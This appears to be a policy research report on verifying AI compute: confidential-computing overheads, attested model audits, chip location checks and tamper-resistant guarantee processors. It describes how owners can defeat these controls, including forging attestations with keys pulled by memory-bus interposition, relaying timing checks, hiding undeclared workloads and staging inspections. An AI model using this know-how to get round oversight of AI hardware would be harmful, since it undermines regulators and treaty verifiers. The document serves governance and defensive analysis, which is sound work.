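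*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that each command sent to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential computing mode. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the serving software sent about 185 commands per step, so the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands and not making the GPU wait while results travel back.

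The table gives Asad and Grunseid's results as lost throughput for serving and as extra time per step for training.

| Workload | B200 GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, tuned | 4 | 1.5% |
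| The same model | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| The same model, short answers | 8 | 14% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same dense model, 8-bit | 8 | 24% |

The training overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, so better software can't remove it. The 8-bit run slows down more because its arithmetic is faster, so communication takes up a larger share of each step.

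Yin and Wang got worse results with default serving software than Asad and Grunseid did after tuning. A B300 lost 13% of its throughput with a 27-billion-parameter dense model and up to 28% with mixture-of-experts models. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in a dense-model test. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

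Attestation also has a gap when a customer uses several GPUs. Yin and Wang ran a protected virtual machine with two B300s, which exchanged 510 gigabytes of data a second, but the server's owner runs the software that configures the switches between GPUs. The attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets, so a customer can see that the links are working but can't verify where the switches may send its data.

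Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes memory and GPU-to-GPU links as unprotected on the H100 and encrypted on Blackwell. Yin and Wang write that the GPU protects its memory with access controls and doesn't encrypt it, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. Encrypting the memory matters only against an attacker who can open the chip package and probe inside. Gu and colleagues say such attacks are outside the scope of Nvidia's protections and would probably destroy the chip.

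Neither Blackwell paper measured work spread across several servers, so the low overheads apply to models that fit on one server. Asad and Grunseid explain that protected mode stops network cards from exchanging data directly with GPU memory, so the data takes a slower route through the main processors. Eight B200s together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by FAR.AI, says that current products are generally unsuitable for large-scale training and for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

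### Matching the evaluated model to the deployed one

Attestation is well suited to showing that a company deployed the same model that passed its safety tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest comparing the weights and code used in the evaluation with those used at deployment. During the evaluation, a protected environment hashes the weights and code, runs the tests, and signs the hashes together with the score. At deployment, another protected environment hashes what it loads and signs the result. If the hashes match, the model is the same. Rounding differences between runs don't affect the comparison because the hashes cover stored files.

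Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025). In their design, the auditor keeps the test questions secret so that the provider can't train on them, and the provider keeps the weights secret. Each side encrypts its files so that only the protected environment can open them. The environment runs the tests and outputs a single score. It then signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes it in a public log.

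When a user later starts a conversation, a new protected environment loads the model and checks its hash against the log. The environment stops if the hashes differ. Otherwise, it signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer can then show a regulator that the answer came from the audited model.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These ran on ordinary processors and had little memory, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared it with the uncompressed model on a GPU:

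| | Protected environment, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, an audit that generates 100,000 tokens takes 15 hours in the protected environment and about eight minutes on the GPU. The protected audit costs 48 times as much, mostly because it runs without a GPU. Even without protection, an ordinary processor costs about 22 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that it could now be a few percent for a model of this size.

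The compression creates a loophole. The protocol lets a provider audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the two models may behave differently, as the gap in the knowledge test suggests. The compressed model might pass a test for dangerous abilities that the full model would fail. With a confidential GPU, the auditor could test the full model if it fits in the protected memory.

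Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out anyone with physical access to the server. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual disputes this in the post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, writing that Nitro has no such encryption and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access to the machine.

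### The 2025 attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat trusted execution environments on Intel and AMD server processors. All three require physical access to the server's memory.

| Attack | Affected products | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel's third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 |
| WireTap | Intel's third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 |
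| TEE.fail | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

The first two columns for Intel follow Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), and the costs of the two earlier attacks come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. WireTap and TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines that had Intel's highest trust status. With these keys, they could sign a report falsely claiming that any given software was running under protection. On AMD's processors, they extracted a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine.

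A GPU's report does not reliably show which server the GPU is in, so the verifier depends on the main processor's report to link the GPU to the server. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. They then ran GPU workloads without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. Someone who can do this can also report whatever model hash the verifier expects.

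Intel repeats in its notice that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD rules out a fix for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no software update could change the memory encryption in current processors. The weakness arose because Intel gave up stronger encryption, which it had used in earlier products, to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

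The security expert Schneier (2025) replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. Chuang and colleagues write that vendors design server processors for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, but many customers buy them so that they don't have to trust the operator.

The remedies available in 2026 try to establish where a processor is and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on a list of those they know to be in one. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that requires evidence from both the chip manufacturer and the data centre operator. Intel has published a specification for a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement by the operator that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual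 engineer writes that the tools for using these endorsements have not shipped.

An attestation from Google Cloud's standard confidential virtual machines does not currently show that the machine is in a Google data centre. Google publishes the firmware, so an engineer could run it on a machine in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same.

### When the prover owns the machine

An ownership endorsement helps a customer who trusts Google's physical security more than an unknown operator's. It helps much less when the data centre's owner is the prover, because the owner is then vouching for itself. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how the platform is physically protected, but an outside verifier can't learn this from the attestation.

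An attacker in a commercial data centre has to get equipment past guards and cameras and use it without colleagues noticing, but in a state's own data centre, the guards and technicians may all work for the attacker. They can take a server apart in private and spend months on it. An attack that destroys some servers still succeeds if it produces one working key that the verifier still accepts.

Attestation is vulnerable to an opponent who owns the chip because it requires the chip to keep a secret from its owner. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts attestation with secure boot, which makes a chip refuse software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot needs only a public key on the chip, so an attacker has no secret to steal, though they might still replace the key. However, secure boot alone doesn't prove anything to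 a remote verifier.

A government might also use legal pressure to obtain signing keys from a chipmaker. The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the necessary root keys, but presents this as speculation. Before relying on American chips, a rival state would have to consider the possibility that the US government has the keys. The same problem affects processors built specially for verification.

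Even a perfectly secure attestation describes only one virtual machine. The owner can start another on different GPUs, or on the same ones later, without telling the verifier. In an assessment written as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of them do undeclared work, they can complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a draft MIRI treaty, in about 116 days.

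### Trusted hardware in an international agreement

MIRI has published two assessments of trusted execution environments for AI agreements, both with a disclaimer that they may not represent the institute's views. In 2024, before the memory attacks, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of attested evaluations to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

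Gloria Z, writing after the attacks, considers current products too vulnerable for a treaty but does not think trusted hardware is fundamentally unsuitable. Software bugs and outdated versions have known remedies. Publishing chip designs and making software builds that anyone can reproduce is possible but would take a lot of money and effort. Chipmakers' control of the root keys and the gap in coverage have no settled solution. She suggests narrowing the coverage gap by combining attestation with power and network measurements, surprise tests of a chip's memory contents, and recomputation.

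She still favours investing in the technology because companies already have commercial reasons to improve it. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed AI services that let customers check that the operator can't read their data. A regulator could use much of the same technology to check which software handles a request. But commercial demand may not make the technology secure enough, because a company gains little from securing a private chat service against a hostile state.

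Aarne (2025) argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that whole data centres should be designed to be verifiable. Processors, GPUs and network chips would all produce attestations. Outsiders would have access to tamper-evident security cameras, and the operator could prove who had entered the building. Aarne expects commercial benefits, since customers and regulators could check security claims for themselves. Ruiloba Portilla, whom Aarne mentored, adds that importers of American chips could show that they were using the chips as promised. Aarne thinks the main needs are further research and precise standards, because governments can't require verifiability or negotiate over it until someone has defined it.

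The cameras and access records address the weakness that the 2025 attacks exposed. An owner would have to defeat them as well as the chip while outsiders watched. Requiring an account of every chip's work in the building would also make it harder to hide a second virtual machine. But Aarne's plan still depends on the chipmakers' keys, and it can't reveal chips in another building. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state, and that outside measurements may be harder to manipulate.

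An owner who extracted a processor's key before the cameras were installed could keep using it afterwards, so inspectors would need to watch the chips from the factory onwards or give them new identities under supervision. Intel's planned endorsements allow for something like the second option, because a factory reset gives the processor a new platform identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. Nvidia's identity key is burned into the GPU permanently, so if an owner ever extracted it, the verifier would have to stop accepting that GPU.

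## Verifying where AI chips are

The identity key inside an Nvidia GPU, which attestation relies on, can also help show which country the GPU is in. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so an exporter may want to show that GPUs it sold to Malaysia are still there. The leading proposal is to measure how long each chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The check doesn't involve the chip's work, so the owner's weights, data and code stay private.

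### How many chips go missing

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The true number is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviewed, says prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Estimates of the total depend on how much smuggling remains hidden. The total is twice the known amount if half is hidden and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

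Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

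The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the export controls, can send inspectors to a buyer's data centre, but an owner can deceive them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. A dummy with a copied serial number can't sign a message with the real GPU's private key.

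### Timing a signed reply

In a timed check, a trusted server called a landmark sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back. The landmark records the round-trip time and checks the signature against the chip's public key. The chip can't prepare its answer early because it doesn't know the number in advance. The signal has to travel both ways, so the distance is at most

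speed of the signal × round-trip time / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second. A 10 ms round trip therefore means the chip is within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark.

The chip is usually much closer than this limit. Suppose it is 400 km away, but the cable route is 600 km long. The signal spends 6 ms in the cable on the round trip, and routers and the signing process add another 4 ms. The landmark measures 10 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Every millisecond of extra delay adds 100 km to the limit. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who signed faster could then make the chip seem closer than it was.

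An owner can always make a chip look farther from a landmark by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the signal would have to travel faster than physics allows. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one shows very little. So the rule has to require chips to prove they are in a permitted place. If it only flagged chips that replied quickly to a landmark near China, smugglers could avoid detection by adding a delay.

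If GPUs are sold to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, a chip that is actually there could answer a landmark in Singapore in a few milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 ms even over a perfectly straight cable. A time limit of 10 ms would distinguish the two locations.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could shorten delays with fast private connections or dark fibre, which is unused cable that a company can lease. This could mislead a verifier who estimates distance from ordinary internet delays, because a direct cable is faster than the usual route. A direct cable can't get around a limit based on the speed of light in fibre. Radio links through the air can exceed that speed, but nothing can exceed about 300,000 km per second. At that speed the round trip to Shenzhen still takes 17 ms.

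### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's measurement defines a circle on the map, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested this on rented GPUs. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, it reports times for 30 landmarks, but the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

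Their results for a machine with a B200 were much better. Of the 169 measuring devices that responded, one reported a time impossibly short for its registered location, so Alpay and Alpay discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 ms, which alone put the machine within 79 km of that device. A verifier therefore gains most from devices close to the declared site. This matters especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 2 ms reply to a device in Hanoi would not rule out a chip on the Chinese side. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users near such borders may need unusually accurate checks.

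These tests timed the machine's network connection without using a signature from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay use a separate test to identify the GPU by a pattern in its memory delays, and argue that this exposes a relay, a computer that answers on behalf of a GPU elsewhere. But one of their sweeps of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, far longer than the network round trip. A relay near the landmark could answer the timed messages while a GPU in another country completed the slower test. Including a signature from the GPU in the timed exchange would prevent this.

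### Stolen keys and silent chips

The signature works only if the key can't leave the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU from Johor to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer behind. While the key remains in the GPU, the small computer has to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, so the reply arrives too late. If the smuggler has extracted the key, the small computer can sign the number itself and reply on time. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem for remote location checks.

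One stolen key may be enough to forge attestations, but each GPU on an export register has to be verified with its own key. Someone who smuggles 10,000 GPUs would need to extract 10,000 keys without destroying the chips.

The verifier also has to trust the landmarks, since anyone who controls one can report false times. The checks must be repeated regularly because a chip can be moved after passing one. They don't work during shipping or storage, when the chips are switched off. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

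A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken or offline. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an honest owner of 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, so a smuggler could report a few hundred missing chips as failures. To detect this, inspectors would need to see the broken chips.

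### What the CSET study compared

Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the main options in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), asking whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The weaknesses in the table come partly from Avellar and Grunewald.

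| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Meets CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check serial numbers | Labour and travel costs; staged equipment | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in selected chips | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | No |
| Video inspection | Cameras or staff show the racks | Staged or AI-generated video | No |
| Inventory software | A program lists the owner's chips | The owner may control the program | No |
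| Satellite positioning | The chip reports its GPS position | False signals | No |
| Network mapping | The verifier looks at which networks the chip uses | Rerouted traffic | No |
| Timed replies | Landmarks time signed answers | Chips in transit or offline | Yes |

Avellar and Grunewald are more positive about mail-in inspections, which they rate as highly effective. In their version, BIS picks serial numbers at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Inspectors could detect a replica by switching the chip on and having it sign a message. The deadline is less convincing as a safeguard, because someone could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in that time.

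The CSET researchers compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Timed replies also scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET describes their cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million for the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Those figures exclude the investigators who would follow up on missing or late replies.

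CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. CSET recommends that BIS let companies try different methods first and consider a mandate after a test period. It also wants one organisation to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after a resale, and a certified third party to run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers run them instead. CSET's arrangement seems safer, since a chipmaker that finds smuggled chips may have to report its own customers.

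### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Timed replies are one option, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" on-site audits would also satisfy the bill, and that owners could prepare for audits held at regular intervals. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill text quoted in the paper supports the point.

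In December, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text is dated 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated bill includes the Act and two other measures on chip exports. On 9 December the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee, and both chambers had yet to hold final votes.

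In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location technology uses communication delays with the company's servers and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for the December hearing, Nvidia's chief executive says the company has "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. But the tool is optional and smugglers have no reason to install it, so it is most useful with honest customers.

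The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether a mandate is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

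### Backdoors, privacy and sales

Nvidia has said publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues in response that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Answering a timed message also requires much less control over a chip than switching it off. But it still requires new firmware on a sensitive device, and a flaw in that firmware could let attackers in.

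China has raised the same concern as a buyer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm this because much of the firmware is secret. The bill's assurances also may not last, because Foster plans to propose a stricter law under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, checked before a chip could connect. Publishing the location code would let buyers inspect it, but they would still have to trust the rest of the firmware and future updates.

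The surveillance objection depends on how precise the check is. A 10 ms limit shows only that a chip is within 1,000 km of a landmark, which may be less than the owner has already told the exporter. A dense network of landmarks could locate a data centre to within tens of kilometres, as in the B200 test. Regulators could reduce the intrusion by recording only whether a chip passed, but they would still need precise measurements near borders such as Vietnam's.

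Opponents also expect lost sales. The trade group ITI argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a mandate would suggest growing US government control over American technology and push foreign customers toward alternatives. The Center for AI Safety expects the opposite, since BIS could approve more exports if it had a way to detect diversion. That benefit would depend on BIS relaxing its restrictions.

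### Chips in the right place

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for a US company or help train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company can also rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and those GPUs would still pass the location check.

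Some powerful chips can enter China legally. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. A location check would correctly show that these chips were in an authorized location.

A verifier trying to establish coverage can use location checks to help update a list of chips like the one Shavit's inspections require. The verifier still has to find out what the listed chips are doing.

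## Tamper-resistant processors that record or restrict AI workloads

A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant box with a listed chip, could monitor what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea under the name FlexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned this overview and two companion reports. The second processor would sign claims about the chip's work without revealing weights, data or code, and it could also block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and colleagues hope it could serve as a neutral inspector where rival states can't agree on a human one.

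### The processor, the enclosure and the links

Petrie and colleagues call the second processor the guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, reads the data and instructions passing between them, and holds a private key for signing claims. It can be much simpler than the AI chip, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the chipmaker's secrets.

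The secure enclosure keeps the owner from altering either processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests embedding a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. Breaking the mesh changes its electrical properties, and sensors with their own battery detect the change. The enclosure then erases the private key, so the chip can't sign any more claims. A harsher version also destroys the chip, for example with a high-voltage surge. A circuit separate from the guarantee processor triggers this response, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

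AI chips are harder to seal in tamper-resistant enclosures than the small security devices that already use them. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening for tools. AI hardware also breaks down often, and technicians couldn't simply open a sealed enclosure to replace a part. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. False alarms would also be costly. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in 1,000 years on average, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about two a week.

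In April 2025, only four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for security devices of this kind. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could.

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and each one, viewed alone, seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore have to join their chips into a cluster with a known membership. The operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then looks up its partners' public keys, generates a random session key, and sends them the session key in a form only they can decrypt. It encrypts everything its chip sends, so a chip outside the declared group can't read the data. An outside body could keep the list of public keys and approve each cluster before it forms.

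*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that compromised chips could undermine this arrangement by passing averaged training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The owner would then have to break open the enclosures of only a handful of chips instead of thousands.

Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends to neighbouring GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's capacity, but Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 11–24% when training on eight B200s.

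### Integrated, retrofitted and interlock designs

Petrie and Aarne compare several positions for the guarantee processor. An interlock is a guarantee processor on the only data path into and out of the AI chip. A chipmaker can build it in, or a third party can add it later, so it overlaps with the other two designs in the table.

| Design | Position | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | On the AI chip or its circuit board | Hardest to remove or deceive | Needs the chipmaker's help; can't protect existing chips |
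| Retrofitted | In a spare slot, or in place of an existing part | Works with existing chips | Easier to disconnect or feed false readings |
| Interlock | On the only data path | Can record or block all traffic without relying on the AI chip | Must keep up with the traffic |

An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes of data per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card, which handles only the slowest of these flows and can be replaced with one from another manufacturer.

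In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data over links that bypass the network cards, so an interlock that monitors traffic through those cards would record only the traffic between groups of 72. The interlock could also read the GPUs' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated owner might falsify the readings.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Suppose a developer claims that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator first switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each chip's interlock then creates a new session ID and sets its operation count to zero. During the run, the interlock counts the chip's operations from its performance counters, the code sent to it, or its power use.

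Ordinary performance counters aren't trustworthy enough because users can reset them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes secure meters that users can't reset. The guarantee processor could also recompute a random portion of the chip's results to check whether the chip did the declared work.

Each interlock keeps a separate count for every chip and attaches the full list to everything it sends, because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 to get 5,000, although the chips have performed only 3,000 operations. With separate counts, A receives a list showing 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, keeps the highest figure it has for each chip, and gets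 a total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes.

The finished model leaves the cluster with a signed certificate containing the list. If the developer wants to keep the details private, the guarantee processors can instead sign a statement that the total is below 10^26.

The developer might still do part of the training elsewhere and bring in the half-trained model disguised as data. The interlocks therefore hash all the data that enters the cluster, and an auditor later examines samples of it to confirm that people produced it. The largest Llama 3 model takes up about 0.8 terabytes and its training text roughly 60, so a disguised model of that size would be more than 1% of the data. A few hundred random checks would almost certainly include part of it, though the auditor would also have to recognise it.

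Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash an auditor had recorded at least three months earlier. A developer limited to 10^26 operations per run would then need ten runs to reach 10^27, and the waits between them would add more than two years. Small amounts of data could enter without the wait, as long as the interlocks recorded how much.

The final count includes all the work that could have influenced the model, so it may be too high. It can also miss work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training data. It covers only chips in the scheme, so FlexHEG still needs a chip registry and a search for hidden data centres.

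### Recording and restricting

A system that only records workloads lets the owner run anything. The owner shows the signed records to a verifier and faces consequences if they reveal a violation, so the enclosure only has to make tampering visible to later inspectors. A system that restricts workloads must block forbidden jobs itself. It must also disable the chip before the owner can remove the restriction, because an owner who openly abandons an agreement no longer cares about getting caught.

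Restrictions also require compulsory updates, or the owner could keep using old rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received new firmware about every three months. A set number of states would have to sign each update, so no single state could change the rules.

A simpler restriction is a licence that lets a chip perform a certain amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version in which each licence names one chip and has a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice. The chip needs a counter that never goes down, even when the power is off. Saving the count after every operation would wear out the memory, so the chip could save it once an hour and use a capacitor to save it a last time if the power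 failed. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of its processors.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, discusses a proposal to spread 10,000 licence-checking circuits, each with about 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Together they would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

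A processor that records or restricts workloads cannot determine what a user intends. For example, a search for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

### Cost and readiness

The reports give estimates for developing the technology but no measured cost per chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate data centre costs rising by 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political backing. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed programme to build a mature prototype. Dalrymple came up with the original FlexHEG concept.

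| Source | Task | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ammann and Dalrymple | Build a mature prototype | About $30 million over 3 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Develop a working version for leading AI chips | $10–100 million |
| Petrie and Aarne | Deploy a retrofit or firmware update, if integration is easy | 2–4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Replace older chips in frontier development with an integrated design | 3.7–7.9 years |
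| Ansari, citing earlier work | Develop on-chip metering and deploy it widely | 5.5–8 years |

All rows except the last come from FlexHEG's proponents. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, considers major changes to chip designs less promising than retrofits. These design changes could take several years to reach production, while companies keep installing chips without the new features.

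Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. In April 2026, Ansari placed on-chip metering, FlexHEG and hardware off switches at levels 2 to 3 on a nine-level readiness scale, which means they are plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention one prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use, but a guarantee processor would also need to measure other things.

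### Why rivals may not trust the same chip

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that researchers should give low priority to building complex chips that two rival states would both trust. Nobody knows how to prove that such a chip has no hidden flaw.

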